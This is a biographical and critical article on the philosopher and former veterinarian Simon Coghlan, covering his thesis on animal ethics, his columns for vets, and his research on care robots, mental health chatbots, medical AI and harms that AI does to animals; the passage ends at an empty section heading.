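# Simon Coghlan: from veterinary practice to the ethics of AI

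## Veterinary training, doctorate and university posts

Simon Coghlan is a moral philosopher and former veterinarian who works on digital ethics, the study of right and wrong in making and using computing technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He is Senior Lecturer in Digital Ethics in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne, and a Deputy Director of the university's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE). Much of his research concerns technology in care and medicine, the effects of AI on animals, and the nature and dangers of the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The University of Melbourne's profile *Dr Simon Coghlan* lists 91 scholarly works, including a framework for classifying the harms AI can do to animals and a chapter on how cosplay can cultivate virtue.

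Coghlan spent many years treating cats and dogs, and wrote a doctorate on how philosophers think about animals, before his first known post in a computing school.

### From the clinic to the computing school

On the title page of his thesis, *Human and Animal Individuality* (2011), Coghlan lists a BVSc (a bachelor's degree in veterinary science), a graduate diploma in philosophy and a master's qualifying course in philosophy, without saying where he took them. In a careers article, *Tech + Ethics* (2022), Chloe Walker writes that his veterinary degree is from the University of Melbourne and that he also has a Master of Bioethics from Monash University. He probably took the Monash degree after the thesis, since the title page does not list it. Neither source gives a year for the veterinary degree.

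He submitted the thesis to the Melbourne campus of Australian Catholic University on 31 May 2011. His supervisor was the moral philosopher Raimond Gaita. Coghlan writes that Gaita's book *The Philosopher's Dog* first interested him in another way of thinking about human and animal life.

For some years afterwards he continued to work as both a philosopher and a vet. When he reviewed a book on the ethics of pet keeping in October 2016, Australian Book Review's author note, *Simon Coghlan*, described him as a philosopher at Australian Catholic University and a vet at a companion-animal clinic in Melbourne. Walker's list includes a philosophy lectureship at the same university and a job at the Epsom Road Vet Clinic, which may be the same clinic.

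The earliest clear evidence of a post at Melbourne is from April 2019, when the broadcaster SBS reprinted his article *The disturbing requests of 'convenient' pet euthanasia*. An accompanying note described him as a part-time research fellow in the School of Computing and Information Systems and its Interaction Design Lab, working on ethics, AI and robots. He was also a veterinarian and a senior lecturer in health ethics at the University of Adelaide. He may have started at Melbourne earlier, because he had a paper on robot pets at an Australian computing conference in 2018, but his published profiles don't give a starting date.

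In February 2020, Adam Cardilini presented a radio interview with Coghlan in *Animals, Robots and Ethics* and called him a senior research fellow in digital ethics. Coghlan still had that rank, by then within CAIDE, when he spoke at a veterinary congress in 2021. Walker calls him a senior lecturer in 2022. He was a deputy director of CAIDE by the end of 2025, but it is unclear when he took on that role.

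According to the University of Melbourne, its Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology founded CAIDE with Melbourne Law School, and the faculties of arts, education and medicine are members. The university's *People* page lists the law professor Jeannie Marie Paterson as director, and Coghlan and the information systems researcher Marc Cheong as deputy directors. Coghlan is also an affiliate of the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which several universities share. The undated ADM+S page *Dr Simon Coghlan* still lists him as a senior research fellow, so the affiliation probably dates from 2022 or earlier. Christine Parker, a law professor and one of the centre's chief investigators, leads a research programme with him on *AI, Technology and Animals*.

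The date he stopped seeing patients is less certain. SBS described him as a vet in April 2019, but ten months later Cardilini spoke of his "previous life" as one. The speaker's note for the 2021 congress, *S. Coghlan*, again describes him as "a moral philosopher and a veterinarian", with over 20 years in private small-animal practice. By February 2026 he was calling himself a former vet. These descriptions need not conflict, since someone with a veterinary degree may keep using the title after leaving the clinic, especially before an audience of vets. It seems most likely that he stopped around 2019 or 2020, but he may have continued for a few more years.

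A computer-science bibliography's page for Simon Coghlan lists a 2011 engineering paper on electrical stimulation of the muscles that stabilise the spine. The paper is almost certainly a namesake's, because Coghlan was finishing a thesis in moral philosophy that year and the other entries on the page all date from 2018 or later.

### *Human and Animal Individuality*

The thesis is primarily about method. Coghlan argues that since the 1970s philosophers have mostly handled the treatment of animals as a contest between ethical theories. Peter Singer argues from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on the welfare or interests of everyone affected. Tom Regan argues from rights and Rosalind Hursthouse from virtue. Each tries to show that one theory is sounder than its rivals, then draws conclusions from it about farms and laboratories. Coghlan rejects this approach, and he uses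 Singer as his main example because Singer's method is so clear and consistent.

Singer starts from a principle of equal consideration, under which similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A being's interests depend on its capacities, above all on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Its capacities therefore determine its moral status, meaning whether we owe it duties for its own sake. Given what animals can feel and how people treat them, the usual neglect of their interests looks like a prejudice comparable to racism. Singer calls this prejudice speciesism.

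Singer's argument relies on a particular view of reason. He compares reason to an escalator that may start in ordinary life but carries the thinker far beyond it, towards the standpoint of an impartial observer. He thinks that people reasoning under ideal conditions would reach the same conclusions. He deliberately avoids appeals to sympathy because he considers reason more universal and more compelling. Coghlan recounts that in the preface to the 1990 edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer admitted he had expected more readers to become vegetarians, and explained that an ideology can persist even after it has been refuted.

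In criticising Singer, Coghlan disputes the assumption that a thought about value must still hold up when it is separated from the words that expressed it and judged by someone those words don't move. He has no serious quarrel with generous views of what apes can feel and understand, and he says explicitly that his criticism doesn't depend on doubting them. Any ethical theory assumes some account of what good ethical thinking is. If that account is too narrow, the theory will miss forms of thought that people rely on when most is at stake, and may replace them with a kind of logic that was never there. Coghlan borrows an anecdote from Bernard Williams about two philosophers writing a book together, one of whom proposed that they get it right first and add the style afterwards. Coghlan thinks nobody can get the subject of humans and animals right that way.

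He takes the alternative from Cora Diamond and Gaita, two philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein. In her 1978 essay "Eating Meat and Eating People", Diamond warned that Singer and Regan had chosen a self-defeating way to improve our understanding of animals. She observed that Singer's arguments can justify a difference in treatment only by appealing to the capacities of the beings concerned. The thesis relies most on Gaita's idea of a "realm of meaning".

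Gaita starts from the familiar experience of being moved by a story or another person's example and saying that we now see something more clearly. He argues that the content of such a thought is sometimes inseparable from its form, so we can't extract a plain proposition and test it in what he calls a "tone-free zone". The standard view requires that test to find out whether we have learnt anything, because it treats being moved as at most a cause of the new belief. Gaita thinks we can still criticise the thought. When we call a response sentimental, for instance, we mean that it gets its object wrong, but only someone capable of being moved can make or understand that criticism. Coghlan says his approach "welcomes and requires" facts and logic, and denies only that they are all there is to thinking well. He adds that facts about what animals feel can enter into the concepts we use to describe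 their lives.

This lets him hold that humans differ from animals in kind and still take animals seriously. The difference lies in the sense people make of human beings as singular and irreplaceable individuals, which shows in the way we speak of "us and them". It does not depend on a capacity, such as language, that animals lack, so finding more of that capacity in apes would not remove the difference. Our concepts for an inner life come from human living, and Gaita admits that this makes them thoroughly human-centred. But a concept's origin does not determine the worth of what we apply it to. Gaita thinks the view is compatible even with regarding other species as our moral equals.

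We have to find out case by case how far the concepts extend. The philosopher Rush Rhees, writing about his dog Danny, found "companion" inadequate and had to call him a friend. The word "friend" does not apply at all to the giant squid that Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, encounters. The biologist E. O. Wilson met the ape Kanzi and sensed a particular individual who was also strange to him. Coghlan takes from Diamond the idea that strangeness need not count against an animal, since we can belong with what is unlike us. This departs from Singer's approach, in which an animal's claims depend on the capacities it can show.

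Coghlan works hardest to answer an objection from Singer and the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argue that ethical thought that draws on a culture's responses will tend to endorse whatever that culture already does. He answers with the novelist J. M. Coetzee's character Elizabeth Costello, who compares the animal industry with the Holocaust. In Singer's fictional reply to Coetzee, a character named Peter calls her view a more radical egalitarianism than he would defend. So a way of thinking that Singer had dismissed as conservative led to a conclusion too radical for the character who represents him.

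This answers the charge of *inherent* conservatism, because a single counterexample is enough. A harder problem is that two people may both think soberly about Costello's comparison, one finding it illuminating and the other obscene, and the realm of meaning has no procedure for deciding between them. Coghlan more or less accepts this. He writes that the critical concepts have "a kind of universality" but do not guarantee the convergence that science can sometimes achieve. In his view, whether reflection turns out radical depends on what we can make sense of. Singer's principle seems to offer better protection to animals that hardly anyone finds moving, such as farmed fish, but Singer himself reported that it had converted few readers.

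Five years later, Coghlan put the constructive half of the thesis into an article, *Humanism, Anti-Humanism, and Nonhuman Animals* (2016). He observes that many writers who attack the prejudice that animals hardly matter also attack the idea that human beings are morally unique, as if the prejudice depended on that idea. He instead tries to overturn the prejudice using what he calls an expansive ethical humanism. He concedes that this approach may seem strange, and claims only that it "might" enrich our conception of animals as ethical subjects.

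### Philosophy for vets

Little of this shows in what he wrote for his fellow practitioners. He had an opinion column, "Vet Ethics", in the trade magazine *The Veterinarian*, and readers could send him their ethical queries. One undated instalment, *Vet Ethics: Man's dominion and the worth of animals*, answers the animal welfare scientist John Webster. Webster had complained that moral philosophers reason from their own values rather than the animals' and end up with careless slogans, such as the claim that man has no right to cause any animal to suffer. Webster preferred to accept human dominion over animals and make it humane.

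Coghlan replies that philosophy has no single position on animals and may lead a person to reject animal rights as easily as to accept them. He points out that Singer's utilitarianism is more than a slogan, since it opposes many industrial farming practices but allows some experiments on animals. Philosophers also consider what animals feel, and Webster himself approvingly quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question is whether animals can suffer. Coghlan answers the charge of impracticality with the maxim "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. His best argument is that the dominion Webster treats as plain realism began as a religious idea and got its intellectual grounding from philosophers, from Plato and Aristotle to Immanuel Kant, so Webster was relying on moral philosophy while dismissing it.

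The column is a fair-minded piece of teaching, and Singer could have endorsed a surprising amount of it. Coghlan notes that many philosophers criticise utilitarianism, but he doesn't mention Gaita or Diamond. He also commends philosophy as thinking "hard and impartially", although in his thesis he had treated the impartial observer as part of the problem.

Coghlan sees the vet as the patient's advocate. He already takes this view in another undated column, *Vet Ethics: How Much Is Enough?*, about vets who sell unnecessary treatment. Writing as a practitioner ("we do more tests"), he distinguishes over-servicing, which aims at a higher fee, from honest error or habit. He says a vet who sees no medical reason for a test must be willing to say so, even to a client happy to pay. With a grant from the animal welfare charity RSPCA Australia, he developed the idea in a journal article, *Strong Patient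 Advocacy and the Fundamental Ethical Role of Veterinarians* (2018).

It applies most sharply to owners who want a healthy or treatable pet put down. Coghlan discussed such a case in the veterinary journal *In Practice* in 2017 (*Euthanasing treatable patients*) and wrote about the issue for the general public in April 2019 (*Why your veterinarian may refuse to euthanise your pet*). In a North American study that he cites, nearly 27% of vets sometimes or often received requests for euthanasia that they thought inappropriate, and just over 75% never or only rarely carried them out. Coghlan argues that refusing is often a vet's moral duty. Some vets fear that an owner they refuse will kill or mistreat the animal at home. He accepts that this may happen but says the assumption often lacks evidence, and that some owners may reconsider. Others object that refusal just passes the job to a colleague,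 which he regards as the lesser wrong.

All this assumes that a painless death can harm an animal. Some welfare scientists deny this because a dead animal has no experiences, and so no welfare to lose. In *Big bills, 'fur babies' and administering a good death* (February 2026), a review of a book critical of the veterinary profession, Coghlan answers that death often deprives animals of valuable experiences. This is the mainstream kind of argument, based on what an animal can experience, and it does not depend on the realm of meaning. In the same review, he defends most vets against the charge of profiteering and suggests that vets should study more philosophical ethics.

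### Teaching digital ethics

He has since made much the same case to people in computing. In 2022 he told Walker he thought "we'll probably all need to know a little bit about" digital ethics, and he advised students to combine computing or data science with a humanities subject such as philosophy or law. That year the Australasian Conference on Information Systems gave him a best paper award, presumably for "Teaching Digital Ethics in Information Systems", which appeared in its proceedings. A review of ways to teach the subject followed in 2023.

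The fullest product of this work is a short textbook, *Transition to Digital Ethics* (2025), which Coghlan wrote with Marc Cheong. The paperback came out in December 2025, although Melbourne lists it among Coghlan's works for 2026. It has 148 pages and seven chapters, and is meant for people who design and build digital systems as well as for interested outsiders. The book begins with what has gone wrong with technology and turns to philosophical and ethical theory only in the fourth chapter. Later chapters cover being "(digitally) ethical" and the lack of any "silver bullet". This order suits readers who know the products but are new to the philosophy, as most of the vets who read his column presumably were.

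Coghlan has also studied AI that watches people in universities. In 2020 he examined software that supervises students sitting exams online, in a paper whose title contrasts a good proctor with "Big Brother". His more recent work is about AI in ordinary classes. A 2025 paper covers students' concerns about AI working alongside their teachers. A 2026 conference paper covers how students think AI that senses and intervenes in their classes would affect their learning, how they feel about it and which ethical questions matter most to them. A journal article from the same year examines who decides whether to adopt such systems and how much power each of them has over the decision.

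## Care robots, mental health chatbots and medical AI

Coghlan's earliest known paper in computing was about robot animals. At a human-computer interaction conference in 2018, he and his colleagues Jenny Waycott, Barbara Barbosa Neves and Frank Vetere asked whether giving older people robot pets instead of live ones was "reinventing the wheel". Live animals can ease loneliness and improve health, but they can also bring health risks and emotional trauma, as Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues point out in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (2021). Robots avoid some of these problems, but they are limited substitutes and may be expensive to buy and maintain.

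The main ethical objection to robot pets comes from Robert Sparrow's *The march of the robot dogs* (2002). Sparrow argued that enjoying a robot pet's company requires a deplorable kind of sentimentality, which violates a weak duty to see the world accurately. He considered making such robots unethical to the extent that it relies on or encourages this delusion.

In 2019 Coghlan and his colleagues asked whether the way people treat social robots could change how they treat animals and each other. Social robots are built to interact with people as companions or carers. Kant claimed that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people, and the robotics researcher Kate Darling extended his argument to robots. In *Can you be cruel to a robot pet?*, part of his column for vets, Coghlan gives the sceptics' reply that a robot feels nothing, so mistreating one seems unlikely to harden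 anybody to real suffering. Darling's supporters could answer that robot animals are becoming realistic enough to fool us, perhaps subconsciously.

*Abusing a robot won't hurt it, but it could make you a crueller person* (2019), a summary of the research for general readers in The Conversation, offers a version of the argument that doesn't require people to believe robots have feelings. People pity characters in films without believing that they feel anything. A robot that struggles, tries to flee and asks bystanders for help might provoke stronger pity or cruelty than fiction does. In one experiment, people told to "torture" a dinosaur robot often refused. In another study, some children kicked and punched a service robot in a shopping mall when their parents weren't there.

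These examples show that people react to robots, but not that the reactions carry over to dogs or human beings. Sceptics also note that there is no conclusive evidence that violent films and games make people violent. The article draws the suitably modest conclusion that the effect is possible and worth monitoring, and that young children may be the most susceptible, but that anti-cruelty laws for robots are perhaps excessive.

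### Asking older people and their carers

For the 2021 study, researchers interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city and largely looked after themselves. The interviewers visited them at home, asked what sort of company they liked and showed them videos of three robots, each about a minute long. ElliQ is a talking home assistant that gives reminders and suggestions without being asked. Vector is a small, toylike vehicle that moves around and answers questions. Biscuit is a furry robot dog that responds to touch and speech but can't talk.

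How people felt about the robots depended partly on how much they liked company. Beth, who was very lonely, liked the idea of ElliQ's chatter because "it breaks the silence of the day". Gwen and Stephanie, who were less keen on company, disliked the chatter. Several people found ElliQ intrusive or feared that it would take control of their lives, and Brianne said she might want to take an axe to it. Others thought that relying on a machine would make them lazy or dull their minds. Carmen worried that a visitor who found her talking to a robot might decide it was "time for her to move on", which would mean leaving her own home.

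Many participants liked Biscuit and thought they would be in charge of it. Some credited it with affection or even compassion. Others found it insulting. Gwen, who had always hated putting on a front for people, said she would have to pretend to be something she wasn't. Stephanie was angry that anyone would think of older people in that way, and she found Vector patronising too. People other than philosophers therefore share Sparrow's complaint about false company, but some of those it is meant to protect don't.

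The videos may explain part of Biscuit's appeal. ElliQ and Vector appeared in promotional videos, whereas Biscuit appeared in a warm BBC news story about a care home. Participants also always saw Biscuit last, after the bossy ElliQ. Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Participants didn't handle the robots, so the study is better evidence of how much older people differ, and what they object to, than of which robot they would still want after a month at home.

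*Social Robots in Aged Care* (2022), by Shuai Yuan, Coghlan, Reeva Lederman and Waycott, draws on interviews with 11 staff from six Australian aged care organisations who had used robots in their daily work. Yuan interviewed them over Zoom in 2020 and 2021. They included nurses, therapists, managers and activity coordinators, and their experience with robots ranged from one month to more than four years. The care homes owned the robots, so staff had to run them without help from a research team.

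The staff valued robot animals most for residents with dementia. One resident who wandered and easily became agitated would sit patting a robot cat all day, so staff could feed her at lunchtime. At another home, staff experimented with Paro, a robot seal, as a distraction while they changed wound dressings, instead of giving painkillers beforehand. Opinions of Nao, a small humanoid robot, were more divided. Staff used it to lead sing-alongs and to play songs for isolated residents who spoke no English. But two staff members who had worked with both kinds of robot said residents soon tired of Nao and stayed interested in the animals for much longer.

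The robots also gave staff some relief from stressful work, and several enjoyed seeing residents happy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that robots are more likely to stay in use in care homes if they benefit both staff and residents. Some residents became so attached to a robot that it was hard to take it away or make them share it, so the researchers suggest giving each resident one where resources allow. This is more realistic with the cheaper robot cats and dogs than with Paro, which costs about US$6,000. Macalupu, Miller and Martin likewise stress the need for staff training and good infrastructure in *Human–robot interactions and experiences of staff and service robots in aged care* (2025).

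These staff were probably more enthusiastic than most, because Yuan's team approached homes that had featured in news stories about their robots and asked some participants to recommend colleagues. The deception objection is also harder to answer here than among people living independently. Two of the staff thought that residents often took the robot animals for real ones, and a third treated them as real out of respect for that belief. Sparrow himself calls the duty to see the world accurately a weak one, and it seems harsh to hold a person with dementia to it. It would be more dangerous if managers saw the robots as substitutes for carers. One therapist said that the robots "kind of act like a staff member", and a short-staffed home could treat that as a reason not to hire anyone.

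### Could a robot give humanistic care?

In *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care*, Coghlan (2021) takes a philosophical approach to the deception problem. He assumes that robots will not become conscious in the foreseeable future and asks whether they could still provide the most distinctively human kind of care.

Coghlan starts by separating functional care, such as lifting or feeding someone, from affective care, which aims to change how they feel. Humanistic care is a special form of affective care in which the carer expresses something of their own humanity and the patient takes comfort from recognising it. He draws on the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who thought a good clinician should see the patient as a fellow traveller as well as a body to repair. The carer might express compassion, a sense of shared vulnerability, or a sense that this person is uniquely valuable. The last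 is similar to the emphasis on irreplaceable individuals in Coghlan's thesis.

Posthumanist critics such as Amelia DeFalco deny that human care is the gold standard. Coghlan agrees that other kinds of care can be valuable, and he is open to seeing a trained dog as a genuine co-therapist. But he thinks a dog can't convey that it understands the patient as a fellow traveller. He also quotes a nurse who worked in an Ebola outbreak and whose protective suit sometimes made her feel trapped inside a robot's body. Her patients couldn't see their carers' faces, which particularly distressed the children. Coghlan takes this as a sign that people still need specifically human care.

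Sparrow and Jennifer Parks object that robots cannot provide such care at all, because they have no feelings and could make a patient feel understood only by deceiving her. Coghlan accepts that a robot can't *have* sympathetic understanding, but argues that it might *express* it. He imagines an android that notices when an isolated patient is low and touches her shoulder in a convincingly human way. He counts this as humanistic care, in a derivative sense, if she takes comfort from what the gesture expresses and not just from its warmth or pressure. Her interpretation must also make sense to other people. A pillow doesn't express human sympathy just because someone imagines that it is embracing her.

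His distinctions produce the following comparison:

| Source of comfort | Can it express care? | Can it express human understanding? | Does it have that understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket that imitates the pressure of a hug | No | No | No |
| Robot seal | Yes | No | No |
| Therapy dog | Yes | No | No |
| Very humanlike android | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Human carer | Yes | Yes | Yes, at best |

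Coghlan argues that the patient can know all this about the android and still find it comforting. People take comfort from the sound of a stream without being deceived about what a stream is.

That comparison gives him little support, because nobody thinks a stream is offering sympathy. Fiction is a closer match, since an invented character can console a reader, but a human author wrote the character's words. By Coghlan's own definition, humanistic care comforts people because they recognise the carer's humanity, and a patient who knows she is with a robot knows it has none. He makes a good case that she could be comforted without being deceived. It is less clear that the comfort would be much like the kind Sacks had in mind, and Coghlan himself calls his sense of the term limited.

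Respess raises a more practical difficulty in *Care Norms and Carebots* (2026). Carers have to reflect on what they care about and improvise as a relationship changes, and Respess thinks robots have a limited ability to do either. A robot counsellor may therefore seem unmoved or condescending when somebody describes a trauma. Such a robot would fall short of even Coghlan's modest version of humanistic care, which requires it at least to appear to understand.

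Coghlan left open whether anyone should build such androids, noting that their need to look very human could count for or against them. Five years later, he and 11 co-authors mostly treated this as a drawback in *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which examines the current enthusiasm for humanoid robots. Séverin Lemaignan works at the company PAL Robotics and a Spanish research institute, AJung Moon is at McGill University, and most of the others are at European universities.

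They argue that a humanoid's gaze, voice and gestures win people's trust before the robot has proved reliable, so designers may end up with "trust-inducing rather than trustworthy machines". They cite the 2021 interviews as evidence that some older people find robot companions infantilising. They also warn that replacing care workers with humanoids might ease a labour shortage but would devalue care as a vocation and take away people's livelihoods.

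The paper's subtitle asks whether responsible humanoids are "a contradiction in terms". Its answer is roughly no, because responsibility belongs to the whole system of people and institutions that design, build and use the robots. But the authors want roboticists to stop treating the human form as inevitable. Much of their case applies to robots of any shape. A wheeled robot with a camera can also record people without their consent, and its manufacturer can also make it hard to repair. The argument about unearned trust depends more on human likeness, and it is a problem for the android in Coghlan's earlier paper, because the features that let the android express sympathy could also lead patients to rely on it too much.

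### A chatbot for someone in distress

*To chat or bot to chat* (2023) is about chatbots that offer mental health information, advice or therapy. One example is Woebot, which gives users exercises drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. Coghlan wrote the paper with Kobi Leins, Susie Sheldrick, Marc Cheong, Piers Gooding and Simon D'Alfonso. Their affiliations covered computing, law and war studies.

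Coghlan and his co-authors use five principles. Four come from medical ethics: avoid harm (non-maleficence), do good (beneficence), respect people's values and choices (autonomy), and treat people without unfair bias or inequity (justice). The fifth, explicability, comes from AI ethics. It requires developers to be open about how a system works and what it does, and accountable for the results. The principles can conflict, and none is absolute.

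Suppose a woman on a long waiting list for a psychologist writes to a chatbot at night. She says she can't sleep, she feels worthless, and her partner has hit her.

Beneficence may favour letting the chatbot help. Coghlan and his co-authors accept that a risky chatbot can be justified if it offers some temporary benefit and the waiting list leaves no alternative. Non-maleficence counts against it, because the chatbot has no real empathy, may miss what matters in her situation, and could draw her away from human help. Coghlan and his co-authors would accept weaker evidence of effectiveness for people who are mildly unwell, but may want well-conducted clinical trials for those at high risk. This is difficult to apply to her because she may have signed up as a mild case and become a serious one, and the people running the service can't know in advance which users will get worse.

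Justice requires that the chatbot work for people like her, not only for the average user, and it may not if its training data left them out. Justice also counts against using chatbots as an excuse to cut human services for people who are already worse off. Under the principles of respect for autonomy and of explicability, the company should have told her, in terms she could follow while unwell, what it does with her messages, who might see them and how strong the evidence for the chatbot is.

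Coghlan and colleagues say that discussions of chatbots typically overlook disclosures of crime, including violence. A therapist may have a legal duty to report some kinds of abuse, but it is less clear whether a chatbot company does. The researchers think justice and beneficence suggest at least an ethical duty to report credible disclosures. But a report might make things worse for the user, and a mistaken one could harm an innocent person. They describe one option, in which software scans every message and passes emergencies to an experienced human moderator, who decides what to do.

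This seems sensible for emergencies, but some people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know a person might read what they write. The authors note that people sometimes prefer a chatbot when a subject is embarrassing or stigmatised. They also don't weigh the woman's autonomy when they discuss reporting, although she may have good reasons not to involve the police yet.

The paper recommends that developers and practitioners weigh the risks and benefits before building a chatbot, and again when they repurpose or retire it. They should seek evidence that it works and tell users how good that evidence is. They should protect users' data, explain how they use it, and plan for disclosures of crime. They should also consult the people who will use the chatbot.

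The five principles set out what developers should weigh, but not how much weight to give each consideration. The authors accept this, and say that no such principle can specify how to apply it in every situation. It is still a weakness, because a company with a product to sell can claim that the benefits of almost any launch outweigh the risks. The demand for evidence is harder to evade, especially if the company has to disclose the evidence to users.

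The paper's 2023 description of many chatbots as giving fairly generic support, in some ways like a self-help book, has dated. Chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can now fit their replies much more closely to what a user writes. This weakens the complaint about generic advice but strengthens the case for testing and human supervision, because developers can't check every possible reply in advance and users may trust a fluent chatbot more than they should.

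### AI in the clinic

Coghlan has also written about AI for doctors and vets. His papers include a governance model for AI in health care (2020), "Trust and medical AI" (2021), on the expertise needed to overcome the challenges of medical AI, and a call to teach AI ethics to medical students (2021). "The three ghosts of medical AI" (2022) is about whether "black-box" systems, whose workings users can't inspect, can deliver. A 2026 article, "Informing Patients About Use of AI Tools", appeared in the medical journal JAMA.

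A patient can't decide whether to trust an AI tool if she doesn't know that her doctor is using it, and the doctor can't fully explain a tool that nobody can inspect. But explanation may matter less than testing. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective, and a patient might reasonably prefer an accurate but opaque system to a transparent one that makes more mistakes. Telling patients that AI is being used in their care could become a formality once most clinics use it routinely.

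In "Ethics of using artificial intelligence (AI) in veterinary medicine" (2024), Coghlan turned to his former profession. His earlier view of the vet as the patient's advocate suggests why the ethics of human medicine can't be applied unchanged to animals. An adult human patient can usually accept or refuse an AI tool, and she bears the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. In veterinary medicine, the owner decides and pays, but the animal suffers from the mistake. Telling the owner about the tool therefore respects the owner's autonomy but may not protect the animal.

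A vet acting as the animal's advocate would have to ask whether the AI tool is good enough for *this patient*, even if the owner is happy with it. The vet would also need to resist a system that recommends profitable but unnecessary tests, and be wary of one whose main attraction is its low price. Small children can't consent to treatment either, but an owner can ask a vet to euthanise an animal because treatment costs too much, which parents can't ask a doctor to do to their child.

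If vets hold AI to a high standard and reject a cheap but imperfect tool, some animals may get no diagnosis because their owners can't afford the alternative.

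## Harm to animals from AI and the dispute over alignment

The developers of veterinary AI intend to help animals, but much of the other AI that affects animals has another purpose, such as producing meat cheaply or driving people to work, and its designers may never have thought about animals. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2023) try to classify the ways AI can harm animals.

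Coghlan and Parker give three reasons for taking the subject seriously. One is that sentient animals matter for their own sakes. Utilitarians, Kantians, rights theorists and virtue ethicists have all defended some version of this claim. Coghlan and Parker also mention the argument from species overlap. We count the interests of humans whose severe cognitive impairments leave them with mental abilities similar to those of some animals, so consistency requires us to count those animals' interests too. This argument is much closer to Singer's approach than to Coghlan's thesis, which criticised that approach.

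Another reason is that harm to animals and harm to people often go together. People who are violent at home frequently attack pets as well as relatives, and factory farms pollute the poor districts where companies tend to build them. Finally, AI ethics has mostly ignored animals, which encourages the impression that AI can't hurt them. To accept these reasons, the reader only has to think that sentient animals have some moral importance, not that they are the moral equals of humans.

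### Five kinds of harm

The harms framework adapts a typology by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser, who mapped the ways in which human activities harm animals. Fraser pointed out that people overlook some harms much more easily than others. Indirect harms are especially easy to miss, although they are sometimes greater than deliberate ones. Coghlan and Parker's version has five categories:

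| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Intentional and condemned | Poachers try to hack the tracking data that conservationists collect on tigers |
| Intentional and accepted | Smart traps recognise feral animals and spray them with poison |
| Unintentional and direct | A self-driving car that learnt to avoid European deer misjudges a hopping kangaroo |
| Unintentional and indirect | Mining and e-waste from AI hardware damage animals' habitats |
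| Foregone benefits | A drug company ignores AI for veterinary medicine because other work pays better |

Some cases are hard to classify. In 2015 the government of Western Australia issued a kill order for a great white shark near a beach, and it knew the shark was there only because scientists had tagged it for research. The government thought this was justified, but Coghlan and Parker discuss it among the condemned harms, as an arguable abuse of data that scientists had collected for a protective purpose. Cases like this make animal privacy, the subject of another paper by Coghlan, seem a less fanciful concern.

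When self-driving cars ignore small animals, the harm is intentional and accepted if programmers decided that speed matters more than rabbits, and unintentional if they never thought about rabbits. This distinction may matter to regulators. Coghlan and Parker suggest that cruelty and welfare laws might deal with intentional harms, while design standards might prevent direct accidents. For indirect harms, governments may need new ways to monitor them, and may have to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

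Livestock farming can produce all five kinds of harm. On a large indoor pig farm, AI might control the lights, temperature and gates, while sensors detect coughing or loss of appetite and trigger a dose of medicine. If a hostile state hacked the system to disrupt the pigs' care, it would cause an intentional harm that almost everyone condemns. Coghlan and Parker mention a recent hack of an American livestock app. The farm's owner would cause an accepted harm by legally using the same system to keep more pigs in less space.

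Bad training data might cause direct accidents. If somebody has labelled sick pigs as healthy, the system may give such pigs too little medicine. If nobody can inspect how the system works, staff may discover the mistake only when the pigs get worse.

The indirect harms develop more slowly. A farmer who no longer walks among the animals loses the chance to notice that one is unwell, and pigs that rarely see people may panic when someone has to handle them. Coghlan and Parker worry that the farmer may come to take instructions from the software, like a worker in an Amazon warehouse, and that people will come to define welfare as whatever the sensors measure. Another group of indirect harms, which they call "epistemic", comes from AI changing how people understand and regard animals. An almost fully automated farm, for example, could make it harder for people to think of pigs as creatures a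 person might care for. Coghlan had already written about related effects in 2021, in one paper on violence against animals in video games and another on whether digital technology in zoos could improve people's attitudes to apes.

The foregone benefit is whatever else the same effort could have achieved. For example, Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse had suggested using AI to find plant proteins that could replace meat and dairy products.

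An automated farm might also benefit pigs in some ways, since a farmer with thousands of them can't listen to each one for a cough. The welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins thinks it is too soon to say whether smart farming will help animals overall. Coghlan and Parker suspect that it won't, because the industry is adopting it to make production more efficient. They add that nobody has firmly established how accurate automated welfare monitoring is on working farms. The industry's motive doesn't settle the matter, since a farmer who cares only about profit still wants fewer sick pigs. It seems likelier that AI will improve the aspects of welfare that increase profits, such as health, and do little for others, such as room to explore.

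### Contented captives

That could leave the pigs better or worse off, depending on what makes an animal's life go well. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in the end. Desire theorists think an animal's life goes well when it gets what it wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as play, company and control over its surroundings, are good for an animal in themselves.

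Coghlan and Parker imagine an AI system that keeps a group of animals in close confinement but cares for them so well that they have many pleasures and little pain. The animals still miss out on many of the activities, choices and relationships that their free-living counterparts have. A hedonist might praise the system because the animals feel good, while an objective-list theorist might condemn it because their lives are impoverished, however pleasant. The two could disagree about whether the system harms the animals even if they agreed about every sensor reading.

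The framework doesn't choose between hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory, because Coghlan and Parker want people with different views to be able to use it. They also think the disagreement often disappears in practice. If an AI system made animals distressed, gave them few pleasures and prevented most of their natural behaviour, supporters of all three theories would call it very harmful, for their own reasons. The framework is also neutral about painless killing, although Coghlan himself thinks death often harms animals.

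This is a sensible way to build a classification, and intensive farms today are much more like the second case than the first. But sellers of smart farming equipment promise roughly the first case. If AI gets better at keeping confined animals healthy and calm, people will have to answer the question the framework leaves open.

The paper also sets aside human-level AI and AI that might be sentient. Coghlan and Parker thought narrow systems, built for particular purposes, were arguably the more urgent moral concern. The paper discusses language models mainly as a source of bias against animals, along with image recognition and recommender systems.

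### Should benefits count as much as harms?

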